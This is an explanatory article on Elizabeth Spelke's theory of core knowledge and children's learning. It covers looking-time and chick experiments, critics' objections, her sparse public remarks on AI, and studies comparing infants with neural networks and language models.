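# Elizabeth Spelke on how children learn and how language models learn

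## Who Elizabeth Spelke is and where she has spoken

Elizabeth Spelke (born 1949) is an American psychologist at Harvard University who studies what human infants know and how young children learn. She is best known for her theory of core knowledge, her name for a few innate, automatic and unconscious mental systems that lie somewhere between perception and explicit belief. "Innate" here means only that the systems already work when an infant first encounters the things they apply to.

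Spelke argues that infants start life with core systems for representing places, objects, number and living beings, among other things, and that they share these systems with other animals. In her view, human children then learn far more than other animals do because they learn a language, which lets them combine what the separate systems represent into new concepts.

Spelke developed this theory before there were large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare with children. LLMs also depend heavily on language, but their makers give them no initial knowledge of objects or people, and they take in vastly more words than a child ever hears. Psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the models' success counts against Spelke's account, or whether their need for so much text counts in its favour. Spelke herself has said surprisingly little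 about this dispute in public.

### Career and books

Spelke graduated from Radcliffe College in 1971 and earned her doctorate at Cornell in 1978, according to the biography in the Collège de France's *How Children Learn*, an announcement of a lecture she gave in Paris. The US National Academy of Sciences awarded her its Atkinson Prize in 2014, and she won the de Carvalho-Heineken Prize for Cognitive Science in 2016. Spelke writes in *What Babies Know* (2022) that the psychologist Jerome Kagan got her started in the study of development, and that Eleanor Gibson, who had tested how newborn goats see depth, set the direction her research has followed since. She ran her first infant laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, then worked at Cornell and MIT before moving to Harvard. She directs Harvard's Laboratory for Developmental Studies, according to *Elizabeth Spelke*, a page from CBMM,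 a research centre to which she belongs.

The laboratory routinely gives babies and children simple tasks. Spelke's Harvard University staff profile, *Elizabeth S. Spelke*, lists current projects on how children group objects into kinds such as foods and tools, reason about other people's goals, master number words and think about geometry. The Harvard Laboratory for Developmental Studies' *LDS newsletter 2025* reports that one of the studies under her direction that year was about children's understanding of halves and wholes.

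Spelke spent twenty years writing *What Babies Know*, the first of two planned volumes, which covers the first twelve months of life. Most of its ten chapters cover one kind of knowledge each, and in each of these she compares experiments on infants with experiments on animals, older children and adults from different cultures. The sequel, *How Children Learn*, is meant to cover the years from the first birthday to the start of school, when children come to understand tools, pictures, maps, counting and other people's beliefs. Those years matter for the comparison with language models because most of what a child does with language happens then. Spelke has since used the sequel's title for at least three public lectures.

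### Looking-time experiments

A three-month-old baby cannot answer questions and can barely reach for things, so much of the evidence for core knowledge comes from the looking-time method. Researchers measure how long infants look at different events and infer what they expect or can tell apart.

To test whether babies expect one solid object to stop another, a researcher might seat a baby in front of a small stage. A ball rolls in from the left and disappears behind a screen, and the researcher lifts the screen to show the ball at the far right. The researcher repeats this until the baby gets bored and looks only briefly. Then the researcher stands a wall in the ball's path, with its top showing above the screen, and rolls the ball again. On some trials, the screen lifts to show the ball resting against the near side of the wall. On others, a hidden trick puts the ball at the far right,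 as if it had passed through the wall.

An observer times how long the baby looks, without knowing which outcome the baby is watching. The baby has already grown bored of seeing the ball at the far right, so a baby who cared only about novelty would look longer at the ball beside the wall. If babies instead look longer at the ball beyond the wall, the researcher has some reason to conclude that the event broke an expectation. Usually a second group of babies sees the same two final positions without any impossible motion, for instance because a hand puts the ball down, to check that babies don't just prefer looking at one of the two pictures.

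Researchers also use looking times more directly, to find out what attracts infants. Spelke reports that newborns look longer at a still face looking at them than at the same face looking away, and that the direct gaze of a sheep or a bird attracts them as much as a person's.

If a group of babies looks a few seconds longer, on average, at one event than at another, the babies can at least tell the two events apart. Spelke acknowledges that it is harder to show they have some concept of a solid object. She writes that there are no "silver bullet" experiments in her field, and that she trusts a conclusion only when many studies with different designs agree. She also recalls that in 1978 she excitedly described her first results on how infants see objects to Henry Gleitman, a senior colleague at Pennsylvania, who replied that her babies did not see objects at all, and at best saw "schmobjects".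 Spelke came to think Gleitman was right, since infants know almost nothing about chairs, cups or cars. She kept using the word "object" because she found invented vocabularies worse, and she invites her readers to think "schmobject" wherever she writes "object".

### Training a language model

An LLM acquires its abilities very differently. Engineers gather a huge amount of text, including much of the public web and large collections of books, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These numbers are random at first, so the network's output is gibberish.

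Training repeats one exercise an immense number of times. The network receives a stretch of text, say "the cat sat on the", and computes a probability for every token that might follow. The training program then checks which token actually came next. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The training text for a large model contains trillions of tokens.

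The network learns grammar and many facts because they help it predict text. Nobody tells it what a noun is or that cats are animals. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, reward it for replies that people prefer, and give it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a test. Many recent models also train on images and sound.

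A network with random parameters looks like the blank slate of philosophical tradition, which is probably why it interests people who argue about innate knowledge. The comparison is rough, because engineers carefully choose the network's architecture and training exercise, and the text it learns from comes from people who already had whatever core knowledge humans have.

### Her ties to AI research

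Spelke's interest in machines predates ChatGPT. She is an investigator at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), which brings together neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists, mostly at MIT and Harvard. Its co-director Tomaso Poggio recalled in CBMM's *CBMM10: Welcome* (2023) that the centre began in September 2013 with money from the US National Science Foundation. It has since become part of the Quest for Intelligence, a larger MIT programme. In 2015 Spelke lectured at the centre's summer school on infants' understanding of objects and the behavioural methods for studying it. In *What Babies Know*, she thanks the centre for including infant research alongside other approaches to the mind.

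Her colleagues there have drawn firmer conclusions for AI than she has. In CBMM's *Developing Intelligence Mission*, a computational cognitive scientist describes the abilities that "Spelke calls core knowledge" as the starting point for building machines that learn as children do. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, in an endorsement printed in Spelke's book, writes that any attempt to build human-like AI should take "deep inspiration" from her account of infants. These are other people's hopes for her theory, and book endorsements rarely express doubts. The centre celebrated its tenth anniversary in October 2023, and CBMM's symposium announcement (2023) lists language models, along with the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as surprising engineering advances that grew out of deep learning.

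Spelke's own aim is more cautious. According to her Harvard profile, in her latest projects she asks whether the way children learn "can be illuminated by, and contribute to, research in artificial intelligence".

### The public record since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, some months after *What Babies Know* came out. The book's prologue compares infants with machines, but those machines play chess and Go.

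Spelke's first major statement after that date was *Précis of What Babies Know*, published online on 30 May 2023, which condensed the book's argument so that other researchers could comment on it. She answered the twenty-five commentaries that followed in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, published on 27 June 2024. It covers the origins of knowledge, the format of mental representations and the borders between core knowledge, perception and thought.

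Between those two publications, on 23 February 2024, she gave an invited talk, "How Children Learn", in Vancouver at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main meetings in the field. Her audience must have had language models in mind. Underline's *AAAI Invited Talk* (2024), the entry for the talk on a platform for conference presentations, lists an automatic English transcript but has no abstract, and it is not clear from the talk's title whether she spoke about LLMs. Of all her appearances, this is probably the most likely to include a direct comment on them.

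Spelke was the speaker at a two-hour event at MIT on the afternoon of 16 January 2025, according to MIT's calendar (MIT, 2025). Much of her recent work is on education. With the economist Esther Duflo and Rukmini Banerji of Pratham, an Indian education charity, she designs and tests ways to help poor children learn. Her talk "Educability" at the Collège de France in Paris was probably related to this work, judging by its title. The symposium programme, *scaling intelligence the human way* (Collège de France, 2025), lists the talk for the afternoon of 1 October 2025. The Collège de France also lists an audio recording, again without an abstract, so the published description doesn't show whether the talk covered AI.

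Her two 2026 lectures have proper abstracts, and neither mentions AI. At Rutgers University on 3 March, she defended core knowledge against three recent challenges. Critics hold that the supposed core knowledge systems are perceptual and not conceptual, that they interact too much to count as separate modules, and that they fail to help children with the symbolic skills taught in school, according to the university's centre for cognitive science (RuCCS, 2026). At Arizona on 17 April, she asked why many children fail to master reading and mathematics at school even though all of them learn so well at home, according to the University of Arizona's *How Children Learn* (2026).

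Two more lectures have undated announcements. "Beyond core knowledge: Language and learning" was MIT's Bidwell Memorial Lecture, and its abstract is the fullest short statement of her view that language explains why children learn better than other animals. The abstract doesn't mention AI, but the biography beneath it in MIT's *Colloquium on the Brain and Cognition with Elizabeth Spelke* mentions her interest in whether children's learning can inform AI research and vice versa. The Collège de France also hosted a "How Children Learn" talk, in a symposium session on fundamental learning. Its announcement has no abstract, and the biography doesn't mention AI. Both announcements refer to *What Babies Know* as a 2022 book, so the lectures date from 2022 at the earliest and could have come before or after ChatGPT.

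The most recent item is a reprint of text from 2022. East China Normal University Press published a Chinese translation of *What Babies Know* in September 2026, and on 20 November The Beijing News printed part of the prologue as *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026). The excerpt includes the passage in which Spelke contrasts infants with AI systems that need far more information. Her examples there are chess and Go, though a reader could easily take the passage for her verdict on the chatbots of 2026.

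No podcast or long press interview in which Spelke discusses large language models has come to light for the whole period since November 2022.

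## How Spelke explains children's fast learning

By the time they start school, children have learned a language, how everyday things behave, and many of the beliefs and customs of the people around them, mostly without lessons. Spelke points out that other animals' learning is either fast or flexible, but not both. A chick quickly learns to recognise its mother, but the same mechanism can't teach it the way home or which plants are poisonous. Pavlov's dogs could have learned that almost any signal meant food, but only gradually. Children's learning is both fast and flexible, and Spelke attributes this to core knowledge and language together.

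### Six systems and their limits

In her summary of *What Babies Know*, Spelke lists six domains of core knowledge: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Agents are beings that move by themselves and act to reach goals. Social beings share attention and feelings and form lasting bonds. A baby's mother is both, but Spelke thinks young infants can see her only as one or the other at any moment.

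The object system represents bodies that hold together, can't pass through each other and move along continuous paths, but it leaves out a great deal else. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a large screen. Then they removed the screen to reveal either both objects or only one. An adult would expect two, but the babies showed no sign of expecting this, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In another experiment, there was a visible gap between two screens, and nothing crossed it. This time, infants did look longer when only one object was revealed. They worked out how many objects there were from the paths the objects could have taken rather than from what they looked like.

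Spelke acknowledges in a note that the findings on continuous motion sometimes fail to replicate when researchers show babies videos instead of real objects. She suspects that editing is the cause, because objects on screen jump when the picture cuts.

The agent system represents actions as efficient and aimed at goals. In one of Spelke's experiments, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when the hand touched it. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the babies looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout route. They didn't look longer if the object had lit up without being touched, so they seem to have cared whether the person caused the change. But newborns watch a hen's movements as attentively as a human's, and three-month-olds don't know what people usually reach for. Before about ten months, infants also show no surprise when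 someone responds to a friendly remark by turning away.

Spelke finds two kinds of geometry in infancy. One is the place system, which represents the distance and direction of the borders of the surroundings. If researchers turn a toddler around with eyes closed in a rectangular room, the toddler looks for a hidden toy in the two diagonally opposite corners that have the right arrangement of long and short walls. A brightly coloured wall would distinguish the two corners, but disoriented toddlers ignore it, just as rats ignore similar landmarks. Toddlers can even find their bearings in a square room if patterns on the walls make it look slightly rectangular.

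The other kind of geometry concerns shape, and the book attributes it to a "form" system. Spelke thinks this system evolved for recognising plants, and she describes it as the least studied of the six. In *Divisive language*, Dillon explains that the place system provides distance and direction, while the form system provides the shapes of closed figures. School geometry combines distance, direction and shape, so neither system is enough for it alone.

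Spelke argues that these gaps support her account. An innate idea of a shoe would have been useless to most infants who ever lived, whereas solid objects and efficient actions exist everywhere. If the systems are hundreds of millions of years old, they could only have kept what was useful to very different animals. The gaps also help researchers identify a system, because a chick, a baby and an adult who all fail in the same unusual way are probably using the same one.

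### Evidence from animals and sleeping babies

To show that an ability is innate, researchers have to rule out the experience that might have taught it. An early model was the "visual cliff" that Eleanor Gibson built with Richard Walk. Animals stood on a central platform with glass on both sides. A patterned surface lay just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark at first walked on both sides, then began to avoid the deep one as their sight improved, although the glass had held them every time. Depth perception is not one of the six systems, but Spelke takes her method from this experiment. The cats also show that an ability can appear late without being learned from mistakes.

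Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, applied the method to objects. They hatched sixteen chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a display at either end. The only object a chick ever saw was a virtual red shape with three lobes. Chicks become attached to such an object as if it were their mother and try to stay near it, so researchers can tell from where a chick goes where it expects the object to be.

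Eight of the chicks spent four days with an object that never went behind anything. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen. In a harder version, one screen slid in front of the object and carried it to the side, and seven of the eight still chose the correct screen.

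The other eight chicks saw objects disappear and return thousands of times. Four of them always saw the object come back from behind the screen where it had vanished, and the other four always saw it come back from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. The four chicks in the second group all still went to the screen where the object had disappeared. The pattern they saw was just as predictable as the first group's, so a chick that only learned what usually happens would have gone to the opposite screen.

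The study tested only four chicks, but they averaged about 1,660 trials each and all behaved the same way. Experience can sometimes damage the expectation, which is a bigger problem for Spelke. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that jump around in plain view develop impaired object permanence. This is hard to reconcile with Spelke's claim that core knowledge is not malleable, unless strange visual input stops the system from growing properly rather than teaching it a new rule. The team also leaves open whether animals that mature more slowly, as humans do, are equally resistant to change.

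The chick experiment led the team to propose that artificial networks might learn more efficiently after a "prenatal" phase of training on internally generated patterns, like the waves of activity that cross an animal's retina before birth. Spelke coauthored this proposal, but it is about learning to see, not about language models.

Chicks also provide evidence about other core systems. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* cites experiments in which newly hatched chicks oriented themselves using geometric features they had never encountered and distinguished between different numbers of objects.

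Spelke relies heavily on a 2023 experiment by Gennari and colleagues for evidence about number in human infants. They placed 256 sensors on the scalps of three-month-olds and played the babies sequences of 4 or 12 tones while they rested or slept. They then used a decoder, a program that learns to recognise patterns in brain signals, to identify which number a baby had heard. Twelve tones usually last longer than four, so a decoder could succeed without detecting number. To prevent this, the researchers chose training examples in which neither total duration nor the length of each tone helped distinguish the two numbers. The decoder still distinguished 4 from 12 in recordings it had not trained on. Without further training, it also did so when the babies were awake and looking at pictures of different numbers of things.

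This is strong evidence that some signal in the infant brain stands for number in both hearing and sight, but weaker evidence that the signal is innate, because three-month-olds have already seen and heard a lot. Spelke therefore pairs it with an earlier study in which newborns looked longer at pictures whose number of objects matched the number of syllables they were hearing. They did this when the numbers were 4 and 12, but not when they were 4 and 8. The infant number system is at best rough, though Spelke thinks the roughness might come from perception or memory rather than the core system.

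### Core systems as simulations

Spelke thinks core systems may work as generative models. She takes the idea from the computational cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare infants' knowledge of objects to the physics engine in a video game. A physics engine stores a rough description of each object's size, position and motion, and computes where everything will be a moment later. An infant's mind could repeat that step to predict where a ball will come out from behind a screen.

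The same program can also run backwards, from what the infant sees to its likely cause. The rule for this is Bayes' theorem:

P(scene | observation) ∝ P(observation | scene) × P(scene)

Suppose an infant sees a ball roll behind a screen and not come out. To use invented numbers, say one screen in ten hides an obstacle, and the ball fails to appear 95% of the time if there is an obstacle and 5% of the time if there isn't. The probability that there is an obstacle and the ball fails to appear is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that there is no obstacle and it still fails to appear is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. When the ball doesn't come out, the probability of an obstacle therefore rises from 10% to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, so the infant has learned something about an object it never saw.

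A model like this would explain the duck and the shoe fairly well, since a program can track rough bodies through space without information about what they are for. The best direct evidence for simulation comes from navigation. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and cells in its hippocampus that normally fire at particular places fire in sequences that match the different routes it could take. Spelke knows of no detailed model of core social knowledge.

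She also guesses that the first model of objects comes from brain activity before birth. Before they can see, fetal mice produce activity that resembles the visual effect of moving through a scene, and she suggests that other activity might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding.

### Why she adds language

Core knowledge can't explain why children learn so much more than chicks do, because chicks have it too. In the abstract of her Bidwell lecture at MIT, Spelke concludes that children must also have a uniquely human way of learning, which depends on the language spoken around them. Other psychologists explain the difference by an innate urge to share experiences, a readiness to be taught or a talent for symbols. She thinks each account is partly right but that all three depend on an earlier ability to learn from what people say.

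Language lets children combine what separate systems represent. In the duck and shoe experiment, babies failed to use the objects' looks to work out that there were two. Xu later repeated the experiment with a voice naming each object as it appeared. Infants of about nine months expected two objects when they heard "Look, a truck" and then "Look, a duck", but not when they heard "Look, a toy" both times. Spelke thinks phrases like these also help infants understand, by about ten months, that someone can act on an object and engage with another person at the same time.

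But combining concepts causes a problem Spelke calls "the curse of a compositional mind". A mind that can freely combine its concepts can form far too many new ones, most of them useless. Her solution is that speakers of a conventional language have already done much of the sorting. Over generations, they have tried to be brief, informative and relevant, so the concepts they needed most tend to have short, common words. For example, Alan Turing wrote of "computing machinery" in 1950, but people said "computer" once the machines became common. Children find short, common words easiest to learn, so they encounter their culture's most useful concepts early.

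A calculation with made-up numbers, which are not Spelke's, illustrates how much this could help. Suppose a child has 20 basic concepts and a new concept is an ordered combination of four of them, with repeats allowed. There are 20⁴ = 160,000 candidates. Picking out one takes log₂ 160,000, or about 17.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. If hearing a word in a familiar situation narrows the candidates to 50, the child then needs only about 5.6 bits instead of 17.3.

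The calculation shows why a child needs some way to narrow the search, but not that children use words to do it. Better evidence might come from homesigners, deaf children who have hearing parents and invent their own signs. They have a language of sorts, but earlier generations haven't shaped it. Spelke predicts that they will learn their culture's concepts more slowly than other children. Some studies find that adult homesigners and users of young sign languages have a limited grasp of exact numbers, spatial relations and mental states. However, she concedes to the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow that if homesigners come to understand acts such as giving a gift as they invent their language, then that concept depends on having a language, not on learning one from others.

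Spelke is less sure about language than about core knowledge. In her summary of the book, she calls it an open question whether language causes the changes in infants' understanding of other people, though she leans towards thinking it does.

### Objections that she needs more innate structure

Some critics think infants learn what Spelke calls innate, while others think she attributes too little to the newborn mind. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) accept that children have innate abstract representations in all six areas, but see no reason to assume that nothing else is innate. A child might also start with attentional biases, special rules for particular subjects, or a sense of what is possible. They question how anyone could form the idea of what might have been without already having some sense that things could be otherwise.

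Margolis and Laurence also reject the curse of a compositional mind as a reason to keep the starting set small. A learner with only a few sensory concepts can combine them forever without finding the right idea, and adults have far more concepts than infants but can still think. They argue that success depends on having something to guide the search, which more innate structure could provide.

Spelke accepts that a sense of possibility may be innate, but she thinks it builds on core knowledge. The rat at the blocked path is already comparing possible routes, and similar activity occurs in animals that have never gone anywhere. She replies to the argument about the curse that she never said a rich innate mind makes learning impossible, since a machine with unlimited time would eventually find every concept. Learning would be slow without a public language, because innate guidance has to suit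 every culture and can't point to the concepts of any one of them. This is a good argument about concepts such as "computer", which differ between cultures, but it is less convincing for a universal idea such as possibility. The example of adults doesn't weaken her case much, since adults have a language to guide them.

Carey, Spelke's colleague at Harvard, makes a related objection. In the abstract of Carey (2024), *The role of language in transcending core knowledge*, she places core knowledge on the perception side of the divide between perceiving and thinking. Spelke reports Carey as arguing that core representations resemble images, so infants also need at least one innate system that is more like a language. Spelke rejects such a neat divide. A graphics engine uses written instructions to produce a picture, and if perception and core knowledge work in a similar way, both share some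 features with images and some with sentences. Spelke's reply depends on the generative models being right, which nobody has yet established.

### Whether core knowledge is really perception

The best developed of the three challenges that Spelke took up at Rutgers in 2026 is that core knowledge is simply perception. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, argues that babies may expect objects to hold together because their visual system represents the world that way. Infants lose track of how much there is when a cracker breaks in two, and adults have similar trouble following an object that splits. Adult vision also keeps track of an object through interruptions of at least eight seconds, so babies may need only vision to remember what went behind a screen.

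Scholl is frank about what doesn't fit his proposal, which he calls a friendly extension of Spelke's theory. Babies respond differently to characters who help and characters who hinder, but nobody has found that vision itself detects helping. Words also affect how infants track objects, whereas language has little effect on the relevant part of adult vision.

Spelke's disagreement with Scholl is friendly enough that she considers whether her book "may be misnamed". She once believed that infants grasp objects by thinking, but research by Scholl and others convinced her that she was wrong. She still doesn't think perception can explain how we understand places or people. An animal has to remember a destination it can't see in order to navigate, and understanding a family requires keeping track of bonds that are never visible. Both abilities also involve the hippocampus, which few scientists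 regard as part of perception. Scholl's case seems stronger for objects and Spelke's for places and social relationships, so the six systems may be less alike than she believes.

Bai, Hafri, Izard and colleagues (2025) continue the dispute in *Core Perception*, arguing that infants often represent objects, numbers and agents as adults do, and that adults' performance on tasks involving these representations looks like perception. A reply, *"Core perception" cannot ignore issues of conceptual content and functional role*, objects that this leaves out what the representations mean and what the mind does with them. Even if Bai and colleagues are right, infants could start life with abstract representations of objects. But children would then need language for more, because they would have to use it to turn what they perceive into concepts.

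### Modules and school mathematics

The abstract from RuCCS doesn't include Spelke's answers to the other two challenges, about modularity and schoolwork, but she discussed similar objections in 2024.

Spelke calls a system "modular" if it runs automatically, whatever a person believes or intends. For example, many adults who lose their bearings in a bare rectangular room say they guessed where the hidden object was, yet they search only the corners that fit the room's shape. Modules can still interfere with each other. When adults see one to three dots, they attend to them as separate objects, and their brains don't respond to a change in number, although they do for larger groups. If an experimenter makes it hard to attend to each dot, the response to number appears for small groups too.

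Language also seems to affect the core systems themselves. Dillon and Yi Lin showed adults two connected lines and asked them to click where the next point should go. Adults told that the lines were a path continued the zigzag, while those told that they were the edges of an object closed the shape. Spelke had argued that core knowledge is too unconscious for ordinary language to express, and she acknowledges that this result suggests otherwise. But the two kinds of geometry stayed distinct even in adults who had learned to combine them at school.

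Some developmental psychologists go further and argue that children revise the core systems themselves, because preschoolers' answers to questions can contradict what infants seem to expect. Spelke replies that only the children's beliefs change. Her reply is plausible, but it could become too convenient, since a defender could attribute every change to belief and everything that stays the same to core knowledge. She suspects that core knowledge depends on older structures beneath the brain's cortex, which would help researchers distinguish it from belief. As far as she knew in 2024, nobody had recorded activity in those structures while infants or chicks did the relevant tasks.

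The challenge about school is partly correct by Spelke's own account. With Esther Duflo and others, she tested preschool games in India that exercised children's rough sense of number, and she reports that these games alone brought no lasting improvement in school mathematics. The team later made games that combined pictures of sets and shapes with number words and symbols. Citing a manuscript unpublished at the time, Spelke says these games had stronger and longer-lasting effects than games with only words and symbols. Her theory predicts this result if children need both core knowledge and language, though the pictures might also have helped simply by making the symbols easier to understand.

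## What Spelke says machines lack, and how the claims have been tested

Spelke published most of her remarks about machines before ChatGPT existed. Her firmest statement is a 2017 commentary she wrote with Joseph Blass, then a computer scientist at Northwestern University. It appeared alongside the paper it discusses, Lake and colleagues' *Building machines that learn and think like people*. Lake's team argued that AI systems would benefit from a basic grasp of physics and psychology, since most of them only found patterns in large datasets.

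Spelke and Blass (2017), in *Intelligent machines and human minds*, welcomed many approaches to the origins of knowledge, but argued that deep learning systems that get their structure from more data than any human could take in "cannot plausibly explain the first steps of learning and development in any animal". They wanted models that start with core knowledge and then learn, as young children do, to map their surroundings, sort objects into kinds and reason about other minds. They thought a working model of an infant could help engineers build machines more intelligent than any that existed.

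This is a claim about animals. Spelke and Blass never deny that a machine might learn what an infant knows in a way that no infant does. Lake and colleagues came closer to denying it in their reply to the commentaries, where they wrote that real intuitive physics and psychology were "unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network". Gradient-based learning repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters by small amounts, and engineers also use it to train LLMs. Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued in their own commentary that machines should learn for themselves with as little hand engineering as possible, though they allowed that physics and psychology might be exceptions. Most of the later experiments test the prediction by Lake's team more directly than Spelke's claim.

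Spelke and Blass devote much of their 2017 commentary to a different worry, whether satellite navigation is good for us. They note that the brain systems we use to find our way also serve memory and are less active when we follow a route passively. They wanted engineers to know such things before releasing a device.

### Remarks from 2019 to 2024

In September 2019 Spelke was a guest on Brain Inspired, a podcast about the brain and AI. The show notes for the episode, *BI 048 Liz Spelke*, list how AI might use what is known about infants as one of the topics, but don't give her opinion on it.

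A better-known remark, that babies are terrible at labelling images and hopeless at mining text yet can do things beyond the reach of AI, is probably not Spelke's. Mind Matters' *Which Is Smarter?* (2020) credits her with it, but the wording goes back to a WIRED article published two months earlier, Knight's *It's Called Artificial Intelligence—but What Is Intelligence?* (2020). Knight makes the comparison in his own voice, just after introducing Spelke, and doesn't quote her. He also writes that even experts like her don't know precisely how babies learn.

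Spelke makes two remarks about machines in the prologue to *What Babies Know*. In one, about abstract concepts, she writes that no person will ever see a perfect circle, finish counting to infinity or touch someone else's thoughts, and neither will "the ablest machine we can build". Her puzzle is how people get such concepts anyway, and she doesn't say that machines can't.

Her other remark compares children with the programs that play chess and Go, which need far more information to learn. She describes these programs as faster versions of the slow, general learning seen in Pavlov's dogs. Berke and Jara-Ettinger write in *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self* that, according to the book, core knowledge and language account for this difference. That is a fair summary, but it makes the passage sound more like a diagnosis of AI than it is. Spelke is explaining how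 children learn, and never argues that a machine would also need core knowledge and language.

In the one relevant sentence of her 2024 reply to critics, Spelke looks forward to using data from large studies of infants to evaluate computational models, and cites as an example the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tests that researchers can give to both babies and machines. She doesn't mention how machines performed on it.

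### How sure she is

Spelke often signals how confident she is. In 2017 she and Blass wrote that the evidence for innate abilities to represent space, objects and agents should be neither surprising nor controversial. In 2024 she said, still firmly but more personally, that it seemed "far more plausible to me" that these systems stay the same throughout life than that children revise them.

She is more tentative elsewhere. She has a "hunch" that experience shapes the brain before birth, and that the most important experiences come from activity the core systems generate themselves. The phrase "largely untested predictions" refers to her narrower suggestion that racial attitudes change through perception and belief while core social knowledge stays fixed. She stands by her claim that learning a language gives infants a new concept of people, but regrets not having considered how other kinds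 of learning might contribute. In the abstract of her MIT lecture, she calls the support from her newest experiments on this "preliminary". In her summary of the book, she says that how children learn is an open question and that her own answer is partial.

Spelke has published no claims about LLMs, so there are none to grade in this way. The closest she has come is the phrase "cannot plausibly explain," which she wrote before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018.

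Others have made bolder claims than Spelke. Her colleague Joshua Tenenbaum says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", whereas humans are intelligent from the start. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes the huge investment in LLMs as a bet that learning patterns in language could be enough to produce superhuman AI. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) applies Spelke's theory most directly. It attributes language models' failure to build complex skills securely on simpler ones to a lack of core knowledge, but treats this as something engineers could fix without abandoning the architecture.

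### Agents

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark consists of short animations in which a simple shape moves around a grid seen from above. In one test, the shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the same object in its new position or to the other object, which is now in the old position. A viewer who thinks the shape wanted a particular object should find the second ending odd. Other animations test whether viewers expect the shape to take an efficient route once an obstacle is gone.

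In a 2023 study in *Cognition*, researchers including Moira Dillon, Brenden Lake and Kanishk Gandhi showed these animations to 11-month-olds and to three neural networks trained on thousands of related animations. Two of the networks were trained to predict the shape's next move, and the third to predict the next frame of video. The researchers measured how long the babies looked, and used the size of each network's prediction error as the equivalent of looking time. The babies expected the shape to pursue objects rather than places, and to move efficiently. The networks didn't reproduce this pattern, and on the swapped objects they did no better than guessing.

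Medical Xpress' *Infants outperform AI in 'commonsense psychology'* (2023) presents the result as evidence of "fundamental differences between cognition and computation". That claim is too strong for a test of three small networks, none of which was a language model. Also, in 2022 a group that included Tenenbaum reported high scores on most of the benchmark's tests for a program with a built-in assumption that agents plan efficiently to reach their goals. This supports the advice to start machines with something like core knowledge, although it can't show that this is the only way.

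Language models have done better when the test is a written story. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave them 40 tasks about false beliefs, such as what someone who hasn't looked inside a mislabelled bag thinks it contains. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman, who has worked with Spelke on generative models, found in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person would believe the label. Newer models may well answer that example correctly.

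Understanding false beliefs is not part of core knowledge. Spelke thinks children learn to do it later, with help from language. If talk about minds is that informative, it isn't surprising that a language model trained on an enormous amount of it learns to answer questions about false beliefs.

### Objects and causes

The evidence about objects has changed the most since 2022, and it has moved against the prediction by Lake's team. That year, a DeepMind group led by Luis Piloto published a network called PLATO, which learned from computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. The group built in the division of each scene into objects by supplying their outlines and having the network keep a separate record for each one. The network then learned to predict what would happen to them. The researchers tested five ideas, including solidity and continuity, by showing it pairs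 of possible and impossible videos. PLATO's prediction errors were larger for the impossible events in all five tests, even after training on the equivalent of only 28 hours of video. Similar networks that didn't represent objects separately did much worse.

Also in 2022, Luca Weihs and colleagues, including the infant researcher Renée Baillargeon, released InfLevel, a benchmark of filmed events based on experiments with babies. They tested ten kinds of video network on continuity, solidity and gravity. Across 60 experiments, the networks scored at or near chance.

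Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta got a different result in 2025 with V-JEPA, a network that had not been given outlines of objects. V-JEPA is trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and it learns to predict an abstract summary of each missing part rather than every pixel. This lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The team then measured its prediction errors on possible and impossible events, without training it further on physics.

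V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 66% on another benchmark and 62% on InfLevel. A version trained on only a week of unique video still did better than chance. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video, did worse and often scored close to chance. The researchers concluded that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

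The score of 62% is a reason for caution. Some InfLevel tests depend on remembering an earlier clip, such as one showing that a container has no bottom, and V-JEPA can take in only a few seconds at a time. Meta researchers then made a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, with more complex scenes. People scored almost perfectly on it, while most of the models the researchers tested in 2025 scored near chance.

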